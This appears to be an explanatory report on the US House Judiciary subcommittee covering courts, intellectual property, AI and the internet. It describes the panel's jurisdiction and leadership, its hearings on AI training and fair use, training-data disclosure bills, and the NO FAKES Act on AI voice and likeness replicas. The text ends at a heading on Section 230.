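# The House Judiciary Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet

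## What is the subcommittee, and what power does it have over AI law?

The Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet is a sixteen-seat subcommittee of the US House Judiciary Committee, which covers subjects including the federal courts, criminal law, immigration and constitutional rights. The subcommittee handles copyright, patents, trademarks and information technology. It held its first hearing on AI and copyright in May 2023 and has had "Artificial Intelligence" in its name since 2025. Its chair, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, leaves Congress in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House.

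The subcommittee can gather evidence and recommend legislation to the full Judiciary Committee, but it cannot pass a law or send a bill to the House floor. Its formal authority over AI is narrower than its name suggests, because its written jurisdiction does not mention AI and several other panels have a claim on the subject.

### Hearings, agencies and subpoenas

The House Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* (2025) establish six standing subcommittees. Each may "meet, hold hearings, receive evidence, and report to the full Committee" on matters within its jurisdiction and on others that the committee's chair refers to it. On this subcommittee, the majority party holds nine seats and the minority seven, according to the committee's *Subcommittee Assignments*. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, is the ranking member, meaning the senior member of the minority party on the subcommittee.

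Hearings are the subcommittee's most visible work, and they are easy to call. The subcommittee's chair picks the date after consulting the full committee's chair, Jim Jordan of Ohio, and normally gives a week's public notice. Only two members need to be present to take testimony, and each member who wants to question a witness gets five minutes. A hearing is therefore good evidence of what the chair cares about, but much weaker evidence of what the subcommittee would vote for.

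Some hearings scrutinize a federal agency. In March 2026, for example, John Squires, the director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, was the sole witness at the House Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026), a hearing on the agency's operations and policies. If a witness will not come or an agency will not hand over documents, the committee can issue a subpoena, which legally requires them to comply. Jordan can issue one himself after consulting the committee's ranking member, Jamie Raskin of Maryland. Issa needs the subcommittee to authorize one by majority vote, with a majority of its members present.

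### How a bill moves, and where most stop

After a member introduces a bill, the Speaker of the House refers it to the committee or committees that cover its subjects. If the bill goes to the Judiciary Committee, the chair decides whether to send it to a subcommittee or keep it in the full committee. The Pro Codes Act, a copyright bill with no particular connection to AI, is an example of this process.

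Private organizations write many of the safety codes that governments later adopt as law, such as fire codes. According to Legis1, the Pro Codes Act would let these organizations keep their copyright after adoption if they meet certain conditions. They have pressed harder for the bill since losing two recent cases in federal court. The subcommittee held a hearing on the subject on April 21, 2026, *Protecting U.S. Leadership in Codes Development and Enhancing Public Access* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). The witnesses included the head of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes such codes.

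Members vote on a bill at a markup, not at a hearing. A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and decides whether to send it onward. The House Judiciary Committee has to publish the text at least 48 hours beforehand, and under its rules, members should submit amendments a day ahead where they can. If the subcommittee holds the markup, a successful vote sends the bill only to the full committee, which can rewrite it or ignore it. The full committee can also skip the subcommittee and mark up the bill itself.

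After the full committee approves a bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether the House votes on it. They can use a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires the support of two thirds of those voting. Otherwise, the Rules Committee, which the leadership controls, sets the terms of debate, and the bill needs only a simple majority. A bill that passes the House must then go through the Senate before it reaches the president.

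Most bills never get this far. They stop in committee, usually without a vote because the chair never schedules a markup. Any bill that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends also expires, and its sponsor must reintroduce it in the next one. The current Congress, the 119th, ends in early January 2027, and any AI bills still before the subcommittee will expire then.

### The panel's history and its new name

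The Judiciary Committee reorganizes its subcommittees from one Congress to the next, and intellectual property has not always been assigned to one. In 2009, the full committee, under Democratic chairman John Conyers, handled copyright, patents, trademarks and information technology itself. A separate Subcommittee on Courts and Competition Policy handled the courts and antitrust law, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Committee on Judiciary Subcommittee Jurisdiction*.

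The present subcommittee dates from 2011, after Republicans won back the House. By the 2013–14 Congress, it had the name it would keep for a decade. The House Judiciary Committee's *Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, and the Internet* lists its jurisdiction then as the administration of the courts, the rules of evidence and of civil and appellate procedure, judicial ethics, copyright, patent and trademark law, and information technology.

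Jordan announced the new name on December 30, 2024, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Announces Judiciary Subcommittee Leadership* (2024), a list of six subcommittees and their chairs for the coming Congress. He gave no reason for the change. At about the same time, the House Financial Services Committee added AI to the title of its subcommittee on digital assets and financial technology. Axios' *Key House tech panels take shape* (2025) took that as a sign of growing emphasis on AI in finance. A similar emphasis may well explain Jordan's choice.

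### The name and the written jurisdiction

The House Judiciary Committee's public page, *The Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet*, describes the panel's subjects in almost the same words as in 2013 and does not list AI. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' page, *Subcommittees*, doesn't list AI either. It also leaves out copyright, presumably by oversight.

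The binding list of the subcommittee's subjects is in the rules that the House Judiciary Committee adopted on January 15, 2025. It is longer than the 2013 list and includes trade secrets, the enforcement of intellectual property rights, the Legal Services Corporation (which funds legal aid) and "emerging technologies". It still does not name AI, though "emerging technologies" is surely broad enough to cover it. Because the two lists are twelve years apart, comparing them does not show that the committee added those words when it renamed the subcommittee.

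Oddly, the same rules do mention AI in the jurisdictions of two other Judiciary subcommittees:

- The Subcommittee on the Constitution and Limited Government has civil rights, civil liberties and tort liability, the law under which injured people sue for damages. Its share of tort law expressly includes product liability. It also has "the effect of the regulation of artificial intelligence" on all of these subjects.
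- The Subcommittee on the Administrative State, Regulatory Reform, and Antitrust has competition policy, bankruptcy and administrative law, with the same clause about AI regulation attached.

A bill about who pays when an AI product injures someone therefore formally belongs to the Constitution subcommittee, as does much of the debate about civil rights and AI. Issa's panel has a clearer claim to intellectual property questions, such as whether a developer may copy books to train a model or whether a patent can cover an invention that a machine helped to make.

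The House Judiciary Committee had wider plans for the subcommittee. Its draft *Authorization and Oversight Plan for the 119th Congress* (2025), from February 2025, proposed that the subcommittee examine "the legal landscape relating to artificial intelligence technology," along with foreign AI laws and their consequences for American interests. The subcommittee would also review the AI guidance issued by the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, and the cybersecurity risks that AI poses to the courts. But the plan limited its oversight of federal agencies' AI work to areas within the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction. Such a plan lists what members intend to examine and does not give them a right to any particular bill.

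The subcommittee has wide freedom to ask questions about AI, but it has clear jurisdiction over legislation on only part of the subject. Jordan can expand that part whenever he likes, because the rules let him refer "other appropriate matters" to any subcommittee, but he can also send an AI bill elsewhere.

### Other committees with a claim on AI

The subcommittee faces more competition for AI legislation from other House committees than from within the Judiciary Committee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has jurisdiction over interstate and foreign communications, consumer protection, and interstate commerce generally. Most proposals to regulate AI companies as businesses, or chatbots as consumer products, fall easily within that jurisdiction. The House Science Committee oversees federal research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards,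 including voluntary ones for AI.

The overlap matters most for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A bill that stopped states from enforcing their AI laws would affect commerce and consumer protection, which the Energy and Commerce Committee handles. It could also affect state product liability law, which falls under the Constitution subcommittee. The House Judiciary Committee also assigned that subcommittee to examine the balance of power between the federal government and the states. Issa's panel has held a hearing on preemption, but it would be only one of several panels that could expect a say in such a bill.

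When a bill falls under the jurisdiction of several committees, the Speaker can refer it to all of them at once, each for the parts it oversees. Delay in one committee can hold up the whole bill, unless the Speaker sets a deadline or House leaders bypass that committee. A narrow amendment to the Copyright Act could therefore come out of this subcommittee alone, but a general federal AI law is very unlikely to.

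Some members partly bridge the divisions between committees by serving on more than one. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat on the subcommittee, is also the ranking member of the Science Committee. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired a House task force on AI, sits on both Science and Energy and Commerce, as Axios noted, but not on Judiciary.

### The AI hearings

The subcommittee's AI hearings began on May 17, 2023 with *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, the first of a three-part series. The main hearings since then are listed below. A "digital replica" is a realistic computer-generated likeness of a real person's voice or appearance.

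| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI and copyright law (Part I of the series) |
| February 2024 | AI and personal identity (Part II) |
| April 2024 | Protection for AI-assisted inventions and creative works (Part III) |
| May 2025 | Trade secrets and international competition in AI |
| September 2025 | State AI laws and a national strategy |
| June 2026 | Online piracy, counterfeiting and digital replicas |

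The two parties presented the last of these hearings differently. The majority's notice, the House Judiciary Committee Republicans' *A Midlife Crisis?* (2026), billed it as a hearing on intellectual property and the internet "after 40". The ranking member's office put AI first in *Subcommittee Ranking Member Johnson's Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Creators* (Johnson, 2026), which described a hearing about creators whose work AI companies use without consent or payment.

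### Issa, Johnson and the change of control

Before entering politics, Issa built Directed Electronics, a maker of car alarms. He holds about three dozen patents, which is unusual experience for someone who writes patent law. He and Johnson have alternated as chair of the subcommittee for more than a decade. Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives Committee on Judiciary* lists Issa as chair from 2015 to 2018, Johnson for the next four years of Democratic control, and Issa again from 2023.

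On March 6, 2026, Issa announced that he would not run again. California voters had approved new district boundaries the previous autumn, and his once safely Republican seat now leaned Democratic. He denied that this was why. In a statement reproduced in News Radio 1470's *Republican Rep. Darrell Issa To Retire From Congress* (2026), he said that his polling was "unmistakable" and he would have won, but that after a quarter-century in Congress it was "the right time for a new chapter". He had also chosen not to run in 2018, when his earlier district became competitive, and returned to Congress in 2021 from a safer one.

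He endorsed Jim Desmond, a San Diego County supervisor, to succeed him. On election night in November, Desmond was far behind Marni von Wilpert, a Democrat on the San Diego City Council. Horton (2026) reported in *Von Wilpert holds commanding lead over Desmond* that she would take the seat if the early results held.

Democrats had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats by November 22, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), so they will choose the chair of every House committee and subcommittee from January 2027. Political Wire's *Raskin Asks Colleagues to Support Him as Judiciary Chair* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Raskin has asked his colleagues to make him chair of the full Judiciary Committee.

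By early December there was no public word on who would lead the subcommittee. Johnson is the obvious candidate because he has chaired it before, is now its ranking member, and won re-election (Newsday, *Democrat Henry Johnson wins reelection to U.S. House*, 2026). Lofgren is senior to him on the full committee, but the day after the election she declared her bid for a bigger post, chair of the House Science Committee (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026).

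The next chair also may not inherit the same panel. The committee adopts new rules at the start of each Congress, and the new majority can rename the subcommittee, spell out its authority over AI, or move intellectual property back to the full committee, as Conyers did. MLex reported in *US midterm elections reshape congressional IP leadership, cloud patent reform prospects* that several of the members who know intellectual property best are leaving, yet some policy advocates see the turnover as an opening for patent and copyright legislation.

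## What has the subcommittee done about AI and copyright?

The subcommittee has gathered a great deal of evidence on AI and copyright, but Congress has not passed a law. Members have worked on whether a developer may copy protected works to train a model without the owners' permission, and on who, if anyone, owns the text, pictures or music that a person makes with the model. Federal courts and agencies have answered much of the ownership question by requiring a human author, but whether training is lawful is still in dispute.

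### Training and fair use

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it. A developer that downloads millions of books or photographs to train a model makes copies, so without permission it needs a legal defense. Most developers rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Under the Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character.
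2. The nature of the original work. Creative works get stronger protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the factors together, case by case, and in AI training the factors often conflict. A commercial developer usually copies whole works, many of them creative, which counts against it. But it uses them to extract patterns rather than to display or sell them, which may count as a new purpose. The market effect is the hardest factor to judge, because a model can produce pictures that compete with a photographer's work without reproducing any of it.

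### The argument in May 2023

Witnesses at the May 17, 2023 hearing mostly argued about this defense. Two thought that training was generally fair use: Sy Damle, a copyright lawyer and former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, and Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Three creators disagreed: Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists; Dan Navarro, a songwriter; and Jeffrey Sedlik, a photographer who heads a nonprofit that helps people identify visual works.

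Damle's argument relied on copyright protecting a work's expression but not its facts or style. He said that training extracts statistical facts and that courts have long allowed copying for that kind of purpose. One of his examples was Google Books, in which the court found it was fair use for Google to scan whole books to build a search tool that showed readers only snippets.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, tested the argument using Taylor Swift as an example. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, Damle thought that downloading all her songs would be fair use if the model only extracted facts from them, and that a new song in her style would not infringe her copyright. He thought a model that reproduced her lyrics might go too far, and that imitating her voice would raise questions under other laws.

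Callison-Burch compared the model to a teenager who learns to sing from Swift's records and infringes only by releasing an album too similar to Swift's. Issa replied that students normally pay for their textbooks. When Damle explained that machines need billions of works because they learn less efficiently than people, Issa answered that being "a bad student" did not excuse anyone from paying.

The creators wanted what Irwin called "consent, credit, and compensation". Sedlik made most of their legal case. He argued that copying a photograph into a training set infringes copyright unless fair use excuses it, regardless of what the model later produces. He also said that stock photo agencies were already selling licenses for AI training. That matters for the fourth fair use factor, market harm, because a developer that takes pictures for free may be depriving photographers of sales. The argument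 is partly circular, though, because photographers are owed a license fee only if the law requires developers to pay one, which is the point in dispute.

It was also unclear how to divide payments among creators. Streaming services can pay musicians by the number of plays, but a model does not play particular songs. Callison-Burch said it was impossible to work out how much of a model's output came from Stephen King and how much from a random poster on Reddit. He added that with a trillion words in a training set, everyone might get a check for two cents. Irwin thought payment would be easier in music, because songs and recordings already have registration numbers and collecting societies already distribute royalties. Navarro could accept a blanket license covering many works, but not a compulsory one, because he wanted to keep the right to refuse.

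Issa suggested that Congress could require developers to make their training data searchable, so that creators could look for their own names and works. He also suggested that if nobody could trace how much each artist was owed, developers could pay for the benefit of "the copyright industry as a whole". That would avoid the need to calculate each artist's share, but it would not help artists who objected to the use of their work, and Issa did not explain who would collect or distribute the money.

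Johnson said he was "hard pressed to understand" how a system that relied almost entirely on other people's work could owe them nothing, "not even notice". Issa expected Congress to find a middle course between Japan, which he understood to allow AI training freely, and Spain, which he thought was moving toward tight restrictions.

### Who owns work made with AI?

At its April 10, 2024 hearing, the subcommittee turned to the ownership of work produced with AI. It started from the premise that only a human can be an author under copyright law or an inventor under patent law. That rule is difficult to apply to work that a person and a model produce together.

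The Copyright Office required artists who registered work made with generative AI to disclose any use of it that was more than trivial and to disclaim the parts the AI had produced. For example, it had refused to protect the images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, which the author made with the image generator Midjourney. The Patent and Trademark Office's guidance, then two months old, allowed patents on AI-assisted inventions if a human had made a significant contribution.

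Kristelia Garcia, a law professor at Georgetown, used her own testimony as an example. If she simply asked ChatGPT to write it, she would have contributed only an idea, and nobody would own the result. If she supplied the points and conclusions, refined the output through repeated prompts and put a few of its sentences into her own draft, she said, she should get a copyright.

Sandra Aistars, a law professor at George Mason, thought the Copyright Office was asking the wrong question. She argued that artists do not count what each tool contributes, so the office should ask whether a work carries out the artist's own conception. She also warned that developers could freely train on any work that lacks copyright. An artist could lose out twice, first when a developer trained on her earlier work and again when the office refused to protect what she made with the model.

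On patents, Claire Laporte of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, wanted the patent office to withdraw its guidance. She said scientists have traditionally developed antibodies by immunizing mice, and by the guidance's logic they might have to disclose that the mouse had an inventive role. Joshua Landau of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had the opposite worry, that foreign rivals might flood the office with machine-generated applications if AI output could be patented.

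None of the four asked for a new statute. Garcia explained that the Copyright Office had decided only four cases involving generative AI, so nobody yet knew what to ask Congress for. "You are, essentially, advising us to do nothing," Jerrold Nadler, then the full committee's ranking member, told them.

Issa was less willing to wait. In the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, he promised a "forward leaning" approach to protecting AI-assisted creations and doubted that any work was wholly AI-generated, since someone had to tell the model what to make. He also argued that if nobody could own a model's output, there would be no revenue from it to pay the artists whose work was used to train the model. For patents, he suggested that applicants disclose their prompts and the AI library they had used, so that others could reproduce the invention. Laporte objected that a patent on a new enzyme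 already has to explain how to make and use the enzyme, and that the prompts are irrelevant to that.

Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, notes that a federal appeals court in Washington later upheld the human-author rule, in 2025. In November that year, the patent office largely adopted Laporte's position, replacing its guidance with a version that treats AI as a tool and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention.

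### The transparency bills

Creators often cannot find out whether a developer used their work, and several members have tried to fix that without touching fair use. The day before the April 2024 hearing, Adam Schiff, then a California Democrat on the subcommittee, introduced a bill to require public notice. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* (2024), anyone who created or significantly altered a dataset for training a generative AI system would have had to:

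- send the Copyright Office a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted works in it, plus a web address if the dataset was public;
- do so at least 30 days before consumers could use the system, or within 30 days of the law taking effect if the system was already available;
- pay a penalty of at least $5,000 for failing to comply.

The Copyright Office would have put the notices in a public database. But developers of existing systems would have had to file their notices months before they knew what counted as "sufficiently detailed", because the office had 180 days after the law took effect to write the rules.

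Issa said at the hearing that the subcommittee would take up the bill. LegiScan's *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* lists Schiff as the bill's only sponsor and records no action after its referral to the Judiciary Committee, where it died.

Schiff moved to the Senate and tried again in February 2026 with John Curtis, a Utah Republican. The U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026) corrects the earlier bill's timetable, so the time limit for existing models starts only after the Copyright Office issues its rules. It covers fewer works because they must be registered, but it also covers models that a company uses commercially but only internally. Copyright owners can sue over a missing notice. Penalties start at $5,000 per failure and are capped at $2.5 million a year per offender.

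The TRAIN Act would let an individual copyright owner demand records, instead of requiring every developer to publish a notice. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House in January 2026. Both had questioned witnesses at the May 2023 hearing. According to *Dean, Moran Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators from Unauthorized AI Training*, from Dean's office, the bill was modeled on the legal process for internet piracy. Moran said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that he wanted creators to have basic facts "before anyone is forced into costly litigation".

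A copyright owner would first draft a subpoena and swear that she believed in good faith that the developer had trained on her work and that she wanted the records only to protect her rights. If the papers were in order, the clerk of a federal district court would have to issue the subpoena, and the developer would have to hand over the material promptly. According to PolicyRisk, the owner would have to keep the material confidential. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. According to Congress.wiki's *TRAIN Act*, a summary of the matching Senate bill, a court could also punish owners who made requests in bad faith.

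### A photographer's options

Suppose a photographer suspects that a developer trained its image generator on her portfolio, because it produces pictures much like hers. She has owned the copyright in each picture since she took it, but under current law she must normally register her pictures before she can sue. She can search the public datasets that some developers use. Sedlik told the subcommittee that he had found thousands of unlicensed copies of his own work in such datasets. If the developer keeps its data private, she generally has to sue on whatever evidence she has and then seek the records through discovery, when each side must disclose evidence. Even if the records prove copying, the developer can still argue fair use.

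Schiff's 2024 bill would have let her check the Copyright Office's database instead, though she might not have found her pictures there, depending on how much detail the developer gave. If the developer had filed no notice, it would have owed a penalty, but the bill gave her no right to sue over the omission. Under his 2026 version, she could sue if she had registered the pictures. A court could order the developer to stop using them until it filed the notice, and to pay her legal fees. The penalty would go to the Copyright Office.

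The TRAIN Act would let her obtain the training records without suing anyone. This would probably help her most, because she could check for her own pictures rather than rely on a developer's summary. She would still need some grounds for her suspicion before swearing to it. The legal presumption would cover only the copying, so the developer could still argue fair use, and she might not be paid even if she had proof.

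The bill would also burden developers. Jiaxin Chen, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that they would have to document their data from collection through training, and that the datasets may be trade secrets. Chen also doubts whether the penalties for bad faith would prevent strategic misuse of the subpoenas. That worry seems fair, since a clerk would check only the paperwork and no judge would review the owner's suspicion before the subpoena went out.

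The TRAIN Act has not become law. The Senate version first appeared in 2024 and never came to a vote in that Congress, according to PYMNTS. In late November 2026, Giella still listed the current version as a proposed bill.

### The Copyright Office and its dismissed head

The Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, meanwhile published its own series of reports on AI. The first, in July 2024, covered digital replicas. The second, in January 2025, covered authorship and concluded that existing law was adequate and that prompts alone generally do not give a person enough control over the output to be its author.

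On May 9, 2025, the office released a pre-publication version of its third report, on training. It expected some training to be fair use, particularly for noncommercial research. But it thought developers went beyond fair use when they copied vast numbers of works to produce commercial content that competed with the originals, especially if they had obtained the works illegally. The office also argued that courts could consider the harm from a flood of AI-generated work, even if no single output copied an original. Still, it advised the government to let the licensing market develop before intervening.

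The White House dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day, two days after dismissing her superior, Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden. Joe Morelle of New York, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, said the timing was no coincidence, though the email dismissing Perlmutter gave no reason. She sued later that month, arguing that only a lawfully appointed Librarian could remove her. A trial judge declined to reinstate her, but in September 2025 a divided appeals court let her return to work while the case continued. The administration took the dispute to the Supreme Court, which in early 2026 postponed its decision until it had ruled on two other cases about the president's power to remove officials.

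The subcommittee had planned to review the Copyright Office's AI guidance during this Congress, but none of its main AI hearings since May 2025 has been about the training report or the dismissal. In July 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism held the most direct congressional hearing on training. At the House subcommittee's June 2026 hearing, Johnson asked whether Congress should make developers disclose the works they train on, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Hearing Confirms Congress is Moving Ahead with Legislation to Protect Creators*. Issa said at the same hearing that copyright law should adapt to generative AI, according to Legis1, but the bills he expected to move next concerned piracy and digital replicas.

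### Leaving fair use to the courts

In legislative recommendations published in March 2026, the White House said it believed that training AI on copyrighted material was lawful, but that it supported "allowing the Courts to resolve this issue". It asked Congress to avoid any action that would affect the outcome, and suggested that Congress consider helping copyright owners negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law.

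In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI against copyright claims in federal court in New York. Giella quotes the department's argument that the United States has a strong interest in "rejecting any argument" that training language models on copyrighted texts is illegal. So the administration was asking Congress to leave the question to judges while urging those judges to side with developers.

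The TRAIN Act is arguably consistent with the White House's advice, because it would leave fair use to the courts. But it would also help more copyright owners sue, and Chen thinks President Trump might veto it as a burden on AI companies.

The rulings so far favor developers on some points but do not settle the matter. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that AI companies' use of books in training was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge also held that downloading pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Raskin told the June 2026 hearing that the settlement covered his own books. The judge in the other case, against Meta, ruled for the company on the evidence before him but warned that such copying would often be illegal.

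The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against the developer ROSS Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The court held that ROSS had not made fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a rival search tool on them. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the decision does not directly answer the fair use question in the OpenAI litigation. Authors and news publishers brought those cases, which were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

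## How would its members protect people from AI copies of their voice and face?

Several members want a federal law that would let people decide who may use realistic AI copies of their voice or face. Their latest bill, the NO FAKES Act, would also give online platforms a strong financial reason to remove unauthorized copies that people report. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Senate version in June 2026, but by early December there was no sign that the House Judiciary Committee had voted on the House version.

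### The gap in current law

Copyright protects a recording of a song, but not the singer's voice. If someone generates a new song in that voice without copying an existing song or recording, the singer usually has no copyright claim. Copyright does not cover a person's face either, though it covers a photograph of it.

People rely on the right of publicity, which lets them control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. It is mostly state law and varies by state. California, for example, protects a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, and New York for 40. Some states protect only their own residents.

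"Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song, featured AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. Drake's side had it removed under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that encourages platforms to take down infringing material when a copyright owner complains. They could use that process only because the song contained a snippet of an older recording.

### The Los Angeles hearing

That account of the Drake song came from Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards. He testified on February 2, 2024, at the second hearing in the subcommittee's AI series, held in Los Angeles. Issa opened the hearing with a fake recording of the late Johnny Cash singing "Barbie Girl" and said Cash's estate should be paid for such uses.

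The country singer Lainey Wilson said she found an advertisement that used a copy of her voice to claim she had lost 70 pounds by eating weight-loss gummies. Members of her crew asked her about the gummies. Each time her team got one advertisement removed, another appeared. Madeleine Dean said that one explicit fake of Taylor Swift got 47 million views before it came down. Johnson mentioned a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

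Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that the law was as weak as this suggested. She told the members that every state that had considered a right of publicity had adopted one, and that Drake, Tom Hanks and the teenagers whose faces appeared in fake pornography could probably all win lawsuits. But when she reported someone impersonating her online, nothing happened until she complained that the impersonator was using her copyrighted photograph, which then came down immediately. Her experience suggests that many victims need a quick way to get a fake removed more than they need a new right to sue.

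Christopher Mohr, president of the Software and Information Industry Association, said he expected courts to treat any such law as a restriction on speech, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript. Congress would therefore have to aim it at specific harms and leave "breathing space" for expressive works. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican who joined from the full committee, replied that robots should not have free speech rights. But the speech at stake belongs to the person who makes or posts a video, and using AI to make a parody does not remove its constitutional protection.

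### Signing away a voice

Rothman's main worry was that a company could end up owning a new federal right to someone's voice or face. She asked members to imagine that Taylor Swift's first record label had obtained permanent rights to her voice. The label could release songs she never sang and, under the bill then before the House, even sue her for singing new ones. She thought people should be able to license their voices for specific uses, but never to sell the right itself.

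Gaetz disagreed and asked why he should not be allowed to sell his voice to a robot and spend the money on a sailboat. Nathaniel Moran also defended the freedom to make such contracts. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, sided with Rothman because he thought selling one's identity blurred the line between a person and a product. Johnson feared that companies would bury the transfer in contracts nobody reads, as they already do with arbitration clauses.

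Issa agreed with Rothman that nobody should be able to stop a living artist from doing future work, but he did not think Congress could ban every transfer. He pointed out that everyone's property passes to somebody at death, and that a group such as the Beach Boys has a sound that belongs to no single member. He also wanted one national standard, and hoped the Federal Trade Commission would use its existing powers against deceptive advertisements like the one Wilson had found.

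### From the No AI FRAUD Act to the NO FAKES Act

The bill Rothman criticized was the No AI FRAUD Act. María Salazar, a Florida Republican, introduced it in January 2024, and its sponsors included subcommittee members Dean, Moran and Glenn Ivey. It would have given every person a property right in their voice and likeness, which heirs would keep for ten years after the person's death, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*. Services that cloned people without permission would have owed at least $50,000 per violation. The text in AGORA's *No AI FRAUD Act* covers any digital "replica, imitation", or approximation of a person, which is broad enough to raise the free speech problem Mohr described. LegiScan's *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024) lists no action after the bill's referral to the House Judiciary Committee.

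The Copyright Office's July 2024 report on digital replicas also called for a federal law, but a more cautious one. It recommended protecting everyone, not only celebrities, and penalizing people who knowingly distribute unauthorized replicas. Like Rothman, it proposed letting people license the right but not sell it. It advised Congress to leave most state law in place.

The NO FAKES Act largely follows that advice. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), senators circulated a draft in 2023, and members of Congress introduced versions in 2024, 2025 and May 2026. Salazar and Dean lead the House effort. Other sponsors of the latest House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), include Moran and Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican on the subcommittee.

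The most developed text is the version the Senate committee approved, the U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). It covers only "highly realistic" computer-generated copies of a voice or likeness that people can readily identify. Every person, famous or not, would hold a right over such copies of themselves, and nobody could sell that right while alive.

A living adult could license the right for up to ten years at a time, in a signed contract with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A license for a child could last five years at most, would need a court's approval and would end when the child turned 18. Union contracts that address replicas would be exempt from these limits.

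This answers much of Rothman's criticism. A label could not own a singer's voice forever, and it could not use the bill to stop her from singing, because a real performance is not a digital replica. But a new artist with little bargaining power could still sign a ten-year exclusive license. After the license ended, the label could also keep using any replica made under it, as long as it kept to the original terms.

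After a person's death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent authorized use of the voice or likeness. The Senate committee made renewal easier by counting the sale of an old recording as use. Johnny Cash died in 2003 and his albums are still on sale, so his estate could probably control replicas of him until 2073.

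The bill makes exceptions for:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage in which the replica is relevant to the subject;
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part;
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- fleeting or negligible uses.

None of these exceptions would apply to sexually explicit replicas. Labeling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defense either.

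The House and Senate bills started as companion bills, but the Senate committee then amended its version. Besides the change for old recordings, the committee added protection for people who accidentally create a replica resembling someone who is not famous. It also exempted characters that players generate or customize in a video game from the rules on user uploads. The House would have to adopt these changes or negotiate over them.

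Neither version would create a single national rule. The Senate text would override state-law claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films. But it would preserve state-law claims that existed on January 2, 2025, and state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law on voices and likenesses that partly inspired the bill, would therefore survive.

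### A cloned singer

Suppose a fan clones a singer's voice, uses it to generate a new song, and posts the song on a video platform. The singer sends the platform a notice that identifies the song and states her good-faith belief that it is an unauthorized replica and that no exception applies.

If the platform removes the song as soon as it feasibly can, tells the singer and the fan, and blocks identical copies that users upload later, it isn't liable to the singer. The fan can contest the removal, but he has to sign a statement under penalty of perjury in front of a notary. The platform may then restore the song after 14 days unless the singer sues.

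Suppose instead that the platform ignores her notice. Under the Senate text, she could claim at least these amounts:

| Defendant | Minimum damages for one song |
|---|---|
| The fan | $5,000 |
| A platform that has tried in good faith to follow the bill's rules | $25,000 |
| A platform that has not | $5,000 for each unauthorized play or copy, up to $750,000 |

A platform with no working system for handling notices would reach the maximum after 150 plays. One with a good system that overlooked her notice might owe $25,000. If her actual losses and the defendant's profits came to more than the minimum, she could claim those instead. A court could add punitive damages for willful violations. If she had an exclusive recording contract, her label could sue too.

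The fan would be liable only if he knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. If he posted anonymously, the singer could get a subpoena from a court clerk to make the platform identify him.

The company whose software he used would probably owe nothing. The bill makes a toolmaker liable only if it designs or markets a product mainly to copy specific people without permission, or if the product has little other commercial use. A general-purpose voice generator would usually meet neither condition.

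### Section 230 and AI-generated content

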